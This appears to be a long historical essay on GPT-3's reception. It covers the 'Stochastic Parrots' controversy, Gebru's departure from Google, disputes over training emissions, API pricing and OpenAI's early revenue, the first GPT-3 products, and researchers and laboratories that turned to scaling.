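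Their second argument was that a huge collection of web text is not necessarily diverse. GPT-2's training text came from pages that Reddit users had linked to, and a 2016 survey found that 67% of American Reddit users were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29. OpenAI's filter for GPT-3's web text favoured pages that resembled those Reddit links, Wikipedia and books, and nobody had measured what it removed. Google's filter for another large collection discarded every page containing any of about 400 banned words, most of them about sex. Bender and colleagues pointed out that this would also remove pages written by and for gay and transgender people.

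"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" recommended that developers collect only as much text as they could afford to document. OpenAI had accidentally left benchmark questions in GPT-3's training text, which supports the paper's concern about undocumented data. But a developer who followed the recommendation strictly probably could not have built GPT-3 in 2020.

### Diverted research and fluent text

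Bender and colleagues also thought large language models were taking researchers away from better work. About 26% of the papers they sampled from three leading language-processing conferences since 2018 cited BERT. They argued that researchers who spent their time testing such models were not developing systems that capture meaning, or methods that work with small, carefully chosen datasets in more languages.

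This argument depends on Bender's earlier claim that a model trained only on text cannot learn meaning. Bender and colleagues wrote that "no actual language understanding is taking place", citing studies in which models did worse after researchers removed accidental clues from the tests. These studies show that the models had taken shortcuts, but not that every larger model would do the same. Someone who expected understanding to come with scale would have seen the same work on language models as the most direct way to achieve it. The point about neglected languages does not depend on this dispute.

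The paper's title comes from its last main argument, which is about how people read. People in conversation guess what the other person knows and intends, and readers do the same with a text whose writer they have never met. Bender and colleagues argued that readers will therefore read intentions into a language model's output when there are none. They called such a model a "stochastic parrot" because it strings together forms of language from its training text according to probability, "without any reference to meaning".

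"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" raised the concern that nobody would be responsible for whether text generated by large language models was true. It cited a study in which GPT-3 wrote in the voice of a conspiracy theorist, and warned that extremists could use the model to fill a message board so that new recruits felt they were among friends. It also cited the 2017 arrest of a Palestinian man by Israeli police after Facebook's translation software turned his "good morning" into "attack them". The arrest shows the harm that a mistranslation can do, but it happened before the large models that the paper was about.

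### Gebru's departure from Google

In November 2020, before the paper was published, Megan Kacholia, a Google executive, told Gebru to withdraw it or remove the names of Google employees. Gebru's manager, Samy Bengio, had a document listing the paper's supposed faults, but Kacholia allowed him only to read it aloud to Gebru. Simonite reports that, according to Gebru's recollection and notes, the document said that the paper was too bleak and that Google had designed its own uses of language models to avoid the problems.

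On 1 December Gebru offered to take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and made future reviews more transparent. If Google refused, she would leave after giving her team time to prepare. She also wrote to an internal mailing list for women, accusing the company of "silencing marginalized voices" and urging colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity because they made no difference. The next day Kacholia rejected the offer and wrote that the end of Gebru's employment "should happen faster than your email reflects".

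Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* contains Gebru's message to the mailing list and a reply to staff from Jeff Dean, Google's head of research. Together with the reports of her other statements, they give two accounts:

| Point in dispute | Gebru | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | She told the public relations and policy staff before writing the paper, and sent it to more than 30 researchers | Reviewers got one day's notice instead of the required two weeks |
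| Google's objections | Managers would not show her the criticisms or discuss them | The paper ignored research on saving energy and reducing bias |
| Her departure | Google fired her | She resigned |

Gebru and Google agree on the main facts about her departure. She had said that if Google refused her conditions, she would arrange a later date to leave. Google refused them and ended her employment immediately, so it is misleading to call her departure simply a resignation.

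Google's reasons are less clear. Dean blamed the quality of the paper and its late submission, but Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said reviewers had always checked his own papers for sensitive information and never for their coverage of earlier work. According to MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020), the draft had 128 references. Gebru blamed racism, sexism and censorship. Some employees suspected Google was protecting a technology important to its search and advertising business, and others suspected rivalry with the company's other ethics teams. Simonite could not establish who decided to block the paper, or why.

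More than 1,400 Google employees and 1,900 other people signed a letter of protest. In February 2021 Google fired Mitchell too, saying she had taken confidential documents out of the company. She had been collecting notes on alleged discrimination, and her lawyers said Google had fired her after she raised concerns about race and gender.

### The energy figures and the work on mitigation

In April 2021 Dean, Patterson, Gonzalez and other researchers at Google and Berkeley challenged the energy figure in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson et al., 2021). They found that the search behind the 284-tonne estimate had released 3.2 tonnes, which made the estimate 88 times too high. Strubell's group had assumed that Google tested full-size models during the search, but Google had used a small stand-in task. Google's data centre and processors were also more efficient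 than average.

The error was serious, but the same study shows that it did not make the worry about GPT-3 baseless:

| Model | Parameters | Share used on each token | Energy for training, MWh | Net emissions, tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meena (Google) | 2.6 billion | 100% | 232 | 96 |
| T5 (Google) | 11 billion | 100% | 86 | 47 |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 175 billion | 100% | 1,287 | 552 |
| GShard (Google) | 619 billion | 0.25% | 24 | 4.3 |
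| Switch Transformer (Google) | 1,500 billion | 0.1% | 179 | 59 |

Training GPT-3 produced nearly twice the carbon emissions in the estimate that Google was disputing. The GPT-3 figure is approximate, because Patterson and colleagues combined OpenAI's measurements with the average emissions of American electricity. They compared it to the emissions from about three return flights of a full passenger jet between San Francisco and New York, which is small for a model that many people could share. The figure also leaves out the energy needed to run the model after training, which both papers warned could exceed the energy used to train it.

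Dean's complaint about missing research was reasonable, but it is hard to see why it justified withdrawing the paper. Patterson and colleagues had not yet written their correction when he complained. According to MIT Technology Review, the draft already mentioned some work on smaller models and on measuring bias, and argued that this work was not enough. The published version also covers ways to shrink models and report their energy use, but gives much less space to methods for reducing bias in an existing model, several of which participants had discussed at the October workshop. Authors can usually fix such gaps by revising, and Bender said she was open to adding references.

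### Whether size was the problem

Yoav Goldberg, a language-processing researcher, agreed with most of the paper but thought it was wrong to blame model size. In January 2021, he argued in *A criticism of Stochastic Parrots* (Goldberg, 2021) that a small model could also waste energy, learn from bad text and produce racist language. He warned that the paper's focus on size might lead people to think small models were safe.

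The energy table supports Goldberg on one point. Switch Transformer had more than eight times as many parameters as GPT-3 but released about a ninth as much carbon dioxide, because it used only a small share of them on each token. But Goldberg went too far when he wrote that none of the paper's concerns was really about size. Bender and colleagues cited a finding that larger models are more likely to reveal personal information from their training text. OpenAI's test with news articles had also shown that readers were more likely to mistake a larger model's text for a person's.

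Goldberg also complained that the paper treated a left-leaning, North American view of the language a model should produce as beyond dispute. He argued that a model of human language should cover slurs, if only to recognise abuse. Several readers replied that Bender and colleagues had described the risks of such language without demanding its removal. Goldberg added a note accepting that someone could read the paper this way, though he had not.

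### How opposition reflected belief in scaling

The main objection to larger models had changed in less than a year. In April 2020 Bisk and others had argued that making models larger would bring too little improvement. Bender and colleagues accepted that transformers "continuously benefit from larger architectures and larger quantities of data", and expected developers to keep enlarging them for as long as this improved performance. When they warned about propaganda and misplaced trust, they were assuming that the models would write convincingly and that companies would use them.

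This shows that critics took larger models seriously as products and as a research direction, but not that they believed the scaling hypothesis, which Bender plainly did not. The attention the paper received is weaker evidence, because much of it came from Gebru's dismissal.

Researchers later remembered the argument as a split in the field. Kalika Bali of Microsoft Research India told Quanta Magazine that the paper raised important points, including the neglect of most of the world's languages, but that she disliked how researchers took sides over it. The arguments between people she respected upset her so much that she left Twitter.

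### Stanford's "foundation models"

In August 2021 more than a hundred people at Stanford proposed calling large pre-trained models "foundation models" in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*. They defined these as models trained on broad data that can be adapted to many tasks. Their examples included BERT, GPT-3 and CLIP, an OpenAI model that connects images with text. Stanford also set up a research centre for such models and held a workshop on 23 and 24 August, according to Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Foundation Models* (2021).

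The Stanford group described two changes. The first was emergence, in which abilities appear during training without anyone designing them. The second was homogenization, in which many applications come to depend on the same few models. An improvement to one of those models could then help every system built on it, but a flaw could also spread to all of them.

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* gives GPT-3's few-shot learning as its example of emergence, describing the ability as neither specifically trained for nor anticipated. Calling it unanticipated is an overstatement, because OpenAI had already tried prompting with GPT-2 and built GPT-3 partly to see whether prompting would work better with a larger model. The report also dates the new era from the end of 2018, when BERT appeared, so by its account GPT-3 strengthened a change that was already under way.

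Several people at the workshop thought the name "foundation models" claimed too much. Jitendra Malik, a computer vision researcher at Berkeley, called the models "castles in the air" with "no foundations whatsoever". He is quoted in *Has AI found a new Foundation?* (2021), a critical essay by Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis that Stanford's new centre, CRFM, put on its website. In a written reply, *Response on "Foundation Models"* (2021), Malik said he liked the idea of training big general models and fine-tuning them, and pointed out that his own group had done this with images in 2014, but he objected to calling the models the foundation of AI.

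Meredith Whittaker of New York University saw the name as rebranding. "They renamed something that already had a name; they're called large language models," she told Tech Brew (2021). Others thought the new name distanced the models from a year of criticism.

The Stanford group had rejected "language model" as too narrow, since the same methods were spreading to images, speech and proteins. They had chosen "foundation" partly as a warning, because a building on a bad foundation is dangerous, and they admitted that nobody yet knew whether these models were trustworthy. But most people think of a foundation as something solid enough to build on, so the name suggested a confidence that the group did not express in the report.

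## Products and customers, September 2020 to December 2021

OpenAI began charging for the GPT-3 API on 1 October 2020, and by March 2021 it counted more than 300 applications using GPT-3. A few of them became real businesses. OpenAI's revenue was still below 30 million dollars in 2022, which suggests that most companies were trying GPT-3 out rather than depending on it.

### What a draft cost

Gwern Branwen posted the new prices on Reddit in early September, before OpenAI had officially announced them. Synced's *Is OpenAI’s GPT-3 API Beta Pricing Too Rich for Researchers?* (2020) listed four plans:

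| Plan | Price per month | Tokens included | Price per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explore | Free | 100,000 | None |
| Create | $100 | 2 million | 5 cents |
| Build | $400 | 10 million | 4 cents |
| Scale | By negotiation | By negotiation | By negotiation |

The free plan ended after three months even if the user had tokens left. Customers on the Create plan who ran out paid 8 cents for each additional 1,000 tokens, according to The Next Web.

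OpenAI charged for the prompt as well as the answer, so the cost of a 500-word draft depended on both. Tech Monitor (2020) reported that OpenAI told customers the complete works of Shakespeare come to 1.2 million tokens. Synced put the same works at 900,000 words, which makes about 1.33 tokens per word. At that rate, a 500-word draft is about 670 tokens, and a 300-word prompt with instructions and a couple of examples adds 400. Those 1,070 tokens cost 5.3 cents on the Create plan and 4.3 cents on the Build plan.

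Users paid for every draft, including those they rejected. Max Woolf gave a range for the share of GPT-3's imitations of his tweets that were usable, with a midpoint of 35%. At that rate, a usable draft would take 2.9 attempts on average and cost about 15 cents, which is very little for a company that would otherwise pay a copywriter.

Running a free website on GPT-3 was expensive. Murat Ayfer ran PhilosopherAI, which wrote short philosophical texts on any subject a visitor typed in. On Reddit he guessed that the site had used 400 million tokens in two or three weeks and that his bill would be at least 4,000 dollars a month. That estimate was too low, because 400 million tokens cost 16,000 dollars at the Build price. He later told Tech Monitor that answering 850,000 queries had cost close to 18,000 dollars by his estimate, or about 2 cents a query. Two thirds of that paid for background prompts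 that visitors never saw. Ayfer expected developers to pass the cost on to users, so that only products people really wanted would survive.

Mark Riedl, a professor at Georgia Tech, thought the prices favoured established companies, since a start-up would need income or capital early. Robert Dale, who wrote a column on the language technology industry, was less sure. In *GPT-3: What's it good for?* (2020), he noted that many online business tools cost under 50 dollars a month, but that there was no comparable product to help judge a fair price for GPT-3.

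OpenAI kept its prices high for almost two years. The Decoder reported that on 1 September 2022 OpenAI cut the price of its largest model from 6 cents per 1,000 tokens to 2 cents, and the price of Curie, a smaller model, from 0.6 cents to 0.2.

### Microsoft's licence

On 22 September 2020 Microsoft (2020) announced that it would "exclusively license GPT-3". A Microsoft spokesperson told Gizmodo that the licence gave the company unique access to the code behind GPT-3, so that it could build the model directly into its own products. Other companies could still use GPT-3 through the API, which ran on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. OpenAI (2020) said the deal would not affect them, and its announcement did not use the word "exclusive". Many readers wrongly took Microsoft's announcement to mean that nobody else could use the model.

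Microsoft had the model itself, while a company that built a product on the API needed OpenAI's approval, paid OpenAI's prices and could lose access if OpenAI changed its mind.

Critics of the licence objected mainly that OpenAI had begun as a nonprofit that promised to share its work. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, told GeekWire that the company should rename itself "ClosedAI". Elon Musk, a co-founder who had left OpenAI's board in 2018, tweeted that the licence seemed like "the opposite of open" and that Microsoft had essentially captured the company. Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, did not object to OpenAI taking the money, which it needed to compete with corporate laboratories, but he thought GPT-3 was "not a fundamental advance", only existing technology on a larger scale.

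Musk later sued OpenAI, and the court documents show that Microsoft's executives had worried about the same thing. GeekWire, drawing on more than 200 of the documents, reported that Kevin Scott, the Microsoft technology chief who announced the licence, asked colleagues in March 2018 whether OpenAI's donors knew of its commercial plans. Scott could not imagine that they had funded an open effort so that it could "build a closed, for profit thing on its back". In October 2020 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told a meeting that they should consider Musk's view. The documents are a partial record because Musk's lawyers chose which ones to file.

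The documents also show that Microsoft had backed OpenAI before GPT-3. Its first investment, a billion dollars in July 2019, included a commercial licence to OpenAI's technology. Nadella testified years later, after the investment had paid off, that he and Scott had judged OpenAI's work on transformers and large language models more promising than other approaches, while Bill Gates wanted Microsoft to develop its own AI. Scott had another motive. In a 2019 email, he wrote that he had become "very, very worried" about how far Google was ahead in training models.

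In March 2021, nine months after the API opened, Microsoft agreed to invest up to 2 billion dollars more in OpenAI. GPT-3 probably contributed to the decision, although the 2019 deal had already given Microsoft an option to invest a second billion.

Etzioni also expected GPT-3 to lead to "an even more vigorous mine-is-bigger-than-yours model arms race", a forecast that has held up well. He wanted to see how Google, Amazon and China would respond. That summer, Branwen had thought an arms race was unlikely.

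### 300 applications and 4.5 billion words a day

On 25 March 2021, OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* gave the first substantial usage figures. More than 300 applications were using GPT-3, tens of thousands of developers were building with the API, and the company generated 4.5 billion words a day on average. Many developers had no background in AI or software engineering, and some told OpenAI that the API was their first experience of programming.

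These counts don't show how many developers paid for GPT-3 or how many were still using it six months later. A hobby project and a company with thousands of customers each counted as one application. The word count includes text that users threw away, so a writing tool that offered five versions of an advertisement added the words of all five to the total, even if the customer used none of them.

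At 1.33 tokens per word, 4.5 billion words a day is about 6 billion tokens. At the Build price, those tokens would have brought in 240,000 dollars a day, or 88 million a year, not counting charges for prompts. OpenAI earned far less than that in both 2021 and 2022, so much of the text must have come from smaller models, free accounts or customers with large discounts. At the price OpenAI later charged for Curie, one of the smaller models, the same output would have brought in only 13 million dollars a year.

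### Tools for writing

Most of the early products were writing aids. Dale surveyed them in December 2020 and found that almost all took a user's text and returned a longer or shorter version. OtherSideAI turned a few key points into a full email in the user's style. Dover expanded short job descriptions, although its tool did not seem to be working when Dale tried it. Kriya wrote personalised requests for introductions and charged 9 dollars for 200.

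Dale thought these were sensible uses because the customer could accept, reject or edit each text. Only the statistics of its training text kept GPT-3's output close to the truth, so Dale advised against using it where the output had to be true. He was wary of FitnessAI, which answered questions about exercise, and of a tool that rewrote legal language in plain English, since the people who needed the tool could not check the result.

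OpenAI's rules pushed developers in the same direction. When the company reviewed an application, it considered, among other things, how open-ended it was. In its launch post, OpenAI had warned that products that let people generate large amounts of text from any prompt were especially easy to misuse. It preferred products that limited the length and subject of the text and had a person check it. The range of products in 2021 therefore reflects what OpenAI allowed as well as what customers wanted. AI Dungeon, an extremely open-ended product that let players type anything, became the subject of a dispute over filtering that year. OpenAI's own content filter was cautious and often flagged harmless text.

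Copy.ai sold subscriptions to writing tools built on GPT-3. A customer chose a type of text, such as an advertisement or a social media post, and described the product. The tool put the description into a prompt, and GPT-3 wrote the copy. By March 2021 Copy.ai had 60 such tools, 30,000 sign-ups and subscriptions worth 53,600 dollars a month, according to *GPT-3-Powered Business Writing Assistant Copy.AI Raises $2.9M* (2021). That revenue had grown 46% in a month. A year after its launch, the company counted more than 380,000 users, of whom just over 5,000 (about 1.3%) were paying.

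Jasper, then called Conversion.ai, grew much faster. In October 2020 its founders, who ran a struggling marketing software company, laid off half their team and began experimenting with GPT-3. In January 2021 they launched a tool that used GPT-3 to write Facebook and Google advertisements from templates. Contrary Research reports that Jasper reached $42.5 million in annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its current subscriptions, for 2021. If that figure is right, Jasper was probably taking in more money than OpenAI.

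Sacra's *AI writing goes enterprise*, a piece of investor research, reports that many of the first customers were freelancers whose first language was not English. They used Jasper or Copy.ai to write marketing copy and resold it at a higher price on sites such as Upwork and Fiverr. Sacra estimates that the two companies kept about 60% of their revenue after the direct costs of the service. On a $50 monthly subscription, the other 40% would pay for about 375 drafts at 5.3 cents each.

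### Summaries, search and characters

Outside marketing, companies usually used GPT-3 on text they already had. Viable fed it survey answers, support requests, chat logs and reviews, and GPT-3 picked out the themes and wrote a summary. In OpenAI's example, a manager asks what frustrates customers about the checkout page, and Viable might reply that the page loads too slowly and that customers want to edit their address and save several payment methods. The manager could act on that at once, but OpenAI gave no error rate, and the manager would have to read the feedback to find out whether GPT-3 had left out a common complaint or exaggerated a rare one.

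Algolia, one of the API's first customers, used GPT-3 in its Answers product to find the passage in a website's articles that best answered a question, such as why a volcano erupts. In its own test on 2.1 million news articles, Algolia reported precision of at least 91% and said that the product correctly answered complex questions four times as often as BERT. Precision is the share of returned answers that are right, so it doesn't count questions that got no answer. Pointing readers to an existing article is a safer use of GPT-3 than having it write the answer.

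Fable Studio used GPT-3 to let Lucy, a character from a virtual reality film, hold conversations with viewers. Invented facts do little harm there, because everything Lucy says is fiction.

Microsoft put GPT-3 into Power Apps, its software for building business applications with little or no programming. This was an early use of the 2020 licence, and it brought GPT-3 to office workers unfamiliar with prompts or tokens. They were also less likely than programmers to spot a subtle mistake.

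### Codex and Copilot

In June 2021 GitHub, the Microsoft subsidiary where programmers store and share code, introduced Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types. It ran on Codex, which OpenAI opened to other developers in August. OpenAI made Codex by fine-tuning its GPT language model on computer code (Kahn, 2023, *The inside story of ChatGPT*). A programmer describes in plain language what the code should do, and Codex writes it.

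A year earlier, Sharif Shameem had needed two examples in the prompt to get web pages from the original GPT-3. Codex did not need examples to show it what kind of text to write, because it had been trained further on code.

Code was a good use for a model that was often wrong, because programmers using Copilot could read a suggestion, ignore it or run it to see whether it worked. Running the code did not catch every error, since a program can run and still give wrong results, but few people who bought marketing copy or summaries had any similar test.

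Prompting had not replaced fine-tuning. Codex was a fine-tuned version of GPT-3, and Sacra reports that Jasper and Copy.ai also built their products on fine-tuned versions. Developers could use prompting to find out in an afternoon whether an idea might work, and companies that had found a use customers would pay for then had good reason to fine-tune.

### Wider access in November 2021

OpenAI had received tens of thousands of applications for the API by September 2020. It ended the waiting list for developers in supported countries in November 2021. Until then, low sales could have been due to OpenAI turning customers away.

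Microsoft began offering OpenAI's models through Azure in the same month. Large companies often prefer to buy from a supplier they already use, so this could have brought in many new customers, but Microsoft let in only a limited number. *Microsoft leveraged its cloud business to access OpenAI's tech* (Carpenter, 2023) reported that broad access came in January 2023, so most Azure customers could not get GPT-3 from Microsoft in 2021 or 2022.

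### What OpenAI earned

OpenAI did not publish its revenue in these years, and the available figures differ in quality:

| Year | Revenue | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Unknown | Sales began in October |
| 2021 | $36 million, annualised | Investor research estimate |
| 2022 | Just under $30 million | Company projection |
| 2022 | $28 million | Press report |

ProPublica's *Openai Inc* shows revenue of 3.48 million dollars for 2020, but this figure comes from a tax return that covers only the nonprofit, whose income was mostly donations. The return lists no income from services, so any money from the API must have gone to OpenAI's for-profit company.

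The estimate for 2021 comes from Sacra's *OpenAI*, which also gives 200 million dollars for 2022. That is about seven times the 2022 figure in the documents Kahn saw and the one that Fox Business' *ChatGPT's wild first year* took from The Information, a technology news site. The two lower figures are more credible because they agree and one of them comes from documents, so Sacra's estimate for 2021 is not very reliable either.

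Even these figures overstate sales of GPT-3, because by 2022 OpenAI was also selling access to models that wrote code and made images. Mira Murati, then an OpenAI vice president, wrote in notes at the time that the goal cited most often inside the company for 2022 was $100 million in revenue. OpenAI's revenue that year was less than a third of that amount.

Costs were far higher. The documents Kahn saw projected 2022 spending of 416 million dollars on computing and data, 89 million on staff and 39 million on other things. They gave the net loss as 544.5 million, the sum of these three costs. This figure seems to leave out revenue, so the real loss may have been nearer 515 million. Woo and Efrati reported about the same loss in *OpenAI’s Losses Doubled to $540 Million as It Developed ChatGPT*, citing people who knew the company's finances, and said it was roughly twice the previous year's.

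Much of the spending went on developing new models, so OpenAI did not necessarily lose money on each prompt it sold. It also did not have to pay for everything in cash. According to The Information, Microsoft's investment included so many Azure credits that OpenAI could train its models practically for free.

### Adoption or trial

Investors put fairly small sums into the first companies built on GPT-3. OtherSideAI raised 2.6 million dollars in late 2020 and Copy.ai raised 2.9 million in March 2021, both ordinary amounts for new start-ups. Larger sums came later, such as the 125 million dollars Jasper raised in October 2022 at a valuation of 1.5 billion (Rogenmoser, 2022, *Jasper Announces $125M Series A Funding Round*). By then Jasper had almost two years of sales to show investors.

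At the end of 2021, industry as a whole was still trying out GPT-3. Marketing copy was the clearest exception, because customers there kept paying. Jasper's recurring revenue rose another 70% to $72 million by November 2022, and Copy.ai's more than quadrupled to $10 million. Copilot put a descendant of GPT-3 into programmers' everyday tools. But OpenAI's revenue was tiny for a technology that people had called a platform for every kind of business. Its approval rules and waiting list explain only part of this, because sales stayed low for a year after the waiting list ended. Some large companies had also begun to train their own models, so OpenAI's sales would not reflect their interest in the technology.

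Microsoft was counting on later models more than on GPT-3's revenue. Altman told employees that Nadella and Scott wanted OpenAI to meet the $100 million target to justify the next investment. OpenAI missed it, but Microsoft invested $10 billion anyway in January 2023. Talks on that investment had begun in summer 2022, before anyone outside OpenAI could have known how popular ChatGPT would be.

Some of the early businesses proved fragile once ChatGPT was released. Woolf had warned in July 2020 that a company whose only advantage was a clever prompt could lose it to a competitor. According to Sacra, freelancers and small businesses cancelled their 50-dollar subscriptions to Jasper and Copy.ai and used OpenAI's ChatGPT instead, which was free or cost 20 dollars a month, and the two companies' revenue stalled or fell. By October 2023 OpenAI was taking in more than 100 million dollars a month,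 over three times as much as in the whole of 2022.

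## Researchers and laboratories that turned to scaling, 2020 to early 2022

Few well-known researchers said in 2020 that GPT-3 had persuaded them to support scaling. But some people changed what they worked on, and several laboratories began building models of similar size long before announcing them. By November 2020, DeepMind was training a model larger than GPT-3, and it kept that model private for a year.

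A remark is weak evidence that someone has changed their mind, because the speaker risks nothing by making it. Publicly admitting to having been wrong is stronger evidence because it is riskier, and so is moving to a new subject, which may mean giving up years of earlier work. Even a company that spends millions of dollars training a large model may be copying a rival's product without believing the rival's theory of intelligence.

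### Hinton's joke

In June 2020 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks then at Google and the University of Toronto, tweeted that extrapolating from GPT-3's performance suggested that "the answer to life, the universe and everything is just 4.398 trillion parameters". *The Scaling Hypothesis* quotes the line without comment above its section on the blessings of scale, where a reader could easily take it as an endorsement.

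The number is a pun on 42, the answer to life, the universe and everything in Douglas Adams's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, because two to the power of 42 is about 4.398 trillion. Hinton was joking about extrapolation at least as much as he was praising GPT-3.

Hinton gave a serious answer on 20 October, in an interview published as MIT Technology Review's *AI pioneer Geoff Hinton* (2020). He said that deep learning would be able to do everything, but only after "quite a few conceptual breakthroughs", such as the transformer, and "a massive increase in scale". He treated the brain's roughly 100 trillion synapses as its parameters and called GPT-3 a thousand times smaller, though by his own figures it was about 570 times smaller. By this comparison, even a model with 4.398 trillion parameters would have less than a twentieth as many as the brain. Hinton thought that GPT-3 must understand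 a lot to write as well as it did, but that it was unclear how much.

Hinton expected to need new ideas as well as larger networks, so he did not fully accept the scaling hypothesis. His views were not a change of mind either, because he had worked on neural networks since the 1980s, when most researchers considered them a mistake.

### Stated changes of mind

Gwern Branwen reversed his view more clearly, admitting that the early advocates of scaling had been right. But he wrote in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that the idea had looked more plausible every year since 2010, so GPT-3 completed a change of mind that had begun a decade earlier.

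Andrej Karpathy, who led AI at Tesla in 2020, gave the GPT-3 paper more of the credit. In a recollection that Willison reposted, Karpathy said that in about 2011 a lack of good ideas had seemed to limit progress in AI, and he was not sure what he would have done with a computer ten times bigger. The GPT-3 paper made him realise that this had reversed, because a program could now get better at many practical tasks just by being larger. He added that this might not last forever.

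Karpathy was speaking from memory, but he described both his earlier belief and what changed it, so his account is more useful than general praise for GPT-3. Branwen had called Tesla's laboratory uninterested in scaling, but an outsider reading Tesla's publications would not have learned that the head of its AI work was changing his mind.

Another conversion from this period probably had little to do with GPT-3. Samuel Albanie, a computer vision researcher at Oxford, had spent months designing networks to suit particular problems. In *Reflections on 2025*, Albanie (2025) recalled that in early 2021 a simple system beat his approach because its developers had used far more computation in pre-training. He walked around a park in shock for an afternoon, and by the time he left he had "the annoying zeal of a convert". Albanie does not name the system, but the date and description fit OpenAI's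 image model CLIP, released in January 2021.

Albanie later found that the roboticist Hans Moravec had argued for computing power in 1976, writing that "with enough power, anything will fly". (Yann LeCun drew the opposite lesson from flight in his comparison with aeroplanes and the moon.) Albanie already knew the research on scaling, but it had not changed his mind. In his view, engineers are convinced only when they see scale win in a field they know too well to be easily impressed, and for many senior engineers this happened only in 2025.

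That would help explain why Chris Callison-Burch and Christopher Potts reacted so strongly when they tried GPT-3 on language problems they knew well, and why GPT-3 apparently did not convince a vision researcher in the eight months before CLIP. But Albanie was writing a comic essay almost five years later, and he now evaluates AI systems for a living, so his account may be embellished.

### Researchers who changed their work

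Sam Bowman became interested in scale before GPT-3, while checking results for a benchmark leaderboard. He told Quanta Magazine that he had come to expect fairly powerful general systems and higher stakes, and that he wanted to know what would happen if the trend continued for a few years.

In October 2021 Bowman published a paper warning language researchers against underclaiming, or describing their systems as weaker than they were. He told Potts (2023), in *Podcast episode*, that he had seen researchers treat exaggeration as a serious offence but understatement as excusable or even desirable. He thought many were reacting to hype from companies such as OpenAI. He worried that a false consensus that models were weak would make it harder to deal with their effects on society, and that people outside the field would stop taking its researchers seriously.

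By February 2023, Bowman was on sabbatical at Anthropic and setting up a group at New York University to study alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. He later joined Anthropic's staff. He also kept looking for exceptions to scaling, and in 2022 he helped run a contest for tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones. The organisers awarded several third prizes, but no entry met their standard for first prize, which required evidence of an important problem that got worse with scale.

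GPT-3 had a more direct effect on Andy Jones, who dropped other work for AI safety and by December 2021 was publishing research with Anthropic. Jones wrongly predicted a rush to build larger models, but this does not weaken the evidence of GPT-3's effect, because Jones made personal sacrifices to act on the prediction.

Some people changed their research because they feared scaling would work. *How I'm thinking about GPT-N* reports that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for mathematical work on AI safety, moved towards the safety of transformers because of OpenAI's work. People who expected scaling to fail would have had little reason to make this change, but the report is second-hand, and MIRI kept much of its research private. The essay also quotes a July 2021 comment by Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who later worked at Anthropic. He wrote that "prosaic alignment",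 which means making AI safe when it is built with roughly current methods, "might be the only kind we get".

### EleutherAI

Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao founded EleutherAI in July 2020 as a chat server for people who wanted to replicate GPT-3 in the open, according to EleutherAI's history. Leahy said on The Jim Rutt Show that it had begun as a bit of a joke between him and some friends (*Transcript of Currents 033*).

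The joke soon took up a lot of their time. According to an anniversary post by EleutherAI (2021), the group used Google processors that Leahy could already access through an earlier project involving GPT-2. OpenAI had not released GPT-3's training text, so volunteers spent months assembling their own collection, the Pile, which they described in a paper on New Year's Day 2021. The next day they announced a deal with a cloud company, CoreWeave, which would supply the processors for a model of GPT-3's size for free. In return, EleutherAI would thank CoreWeave publicly and let anyone download the model.

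EleutherAI released models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters in March 2021 and one with 6 billion in June. Members had considered the first two practice and were surprised when people downloaded them more than 100,000 times. By then their software could handle a model with 175 billion parameters, but a worldwide shortage of processors delayed them. In 2022 they released a model with 20 billion, about a ninth of GPT-3's size. Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022) wrote in *GPT-NeoX-20B* that it was, to their knowledge, the largest dense model of its type that anyone could download.

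The founders' effort is good evidence that they took scaling seriously, but weaker evidence that GPT-3 had changed their minds, since Leahy had already worked on large models. EleutherAI gave safety research as a main motive, arguing that outsiders could not study the risks of models that companies kept private. Members had other reasons too. One was bored. Another, Shivanshu Purohit, was annoyed at not getting access to the API, and began to think about AI safety only after joining.

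The anniversary post jokes that GPT-3 left the entire machine learning world unimpressed, apart from "one small group of indomitable nerds". Like Branwen, the group had an incentive to remember itself as nearly alone in being impressed. But Thomas McCoy, a linguist now at Yale, told Quanta Magazine that everyone had just read the GPT-3 paper and was gossiping about it, as if it were the last episode of *Game of Thrones*.

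### The founders of Anthropic

Dario Amodei, who had led the research on GPT-3, left OpenAI at the end of 2020. He and several colleagues founded Anthropic, which announced itself in May 2021 with $124 million from investors. Five other founders had worked on the GPT-3 paper: Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Benjamin Mann and Sam McCandlish.

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI over how to handle scaling. Amodei later said the group believed that models would keep improving with more computation, but also that scaling alone would not make them safe. Their belief in scaling predated GPT-3. Kaplan and McCandlish had helped measure the scaling laws in January 2020.

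Anthropic's investors put a lot of money behind this belief, about 25 times the estimated computing cost of GPT-3's training run. But they were unusual investors. Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder who led the round, had worried about the dangers of AI for years and might have backed a safety-minded company even without GPT-3.

### Researchers who did not move

LeCun and Gary Marcus still thought that AI needed a different approach, and Emily Bender still denied that language models understood anything. In the October 2020 interview with MIT Technology Review, Hinton mentioned another sceptic, his friend Hector Levesque, who believed in building AI from explicit symbols. Hinton disagreed with him but called the approach perfectly reasonable to try. Levesque had proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge, which large models later solved.

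Ray Mooney, who directs the AI laboratory at the University of Texas at Austin, accepted that larger models worked better, but not that they were the right approach. He told Quanta Magazine in 2025 that he still did not think the transformer was conceptually the right model for language, but that he hadn't realised how much it could do with enough data.

These researchers remained prominent in the field after holding out. Bender was president of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the field's main professional body, in 2024. Anna Rogers, who had refused to test GPT-3 for free, became editor-in-chief of the association's peer review system.

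### Large models after GPT-3

The first publicly announced dense model of GPT-3's size from another developer came 11 months after the GPT-3 paper. The months in the table run from 28 May 2020 and are rounded:

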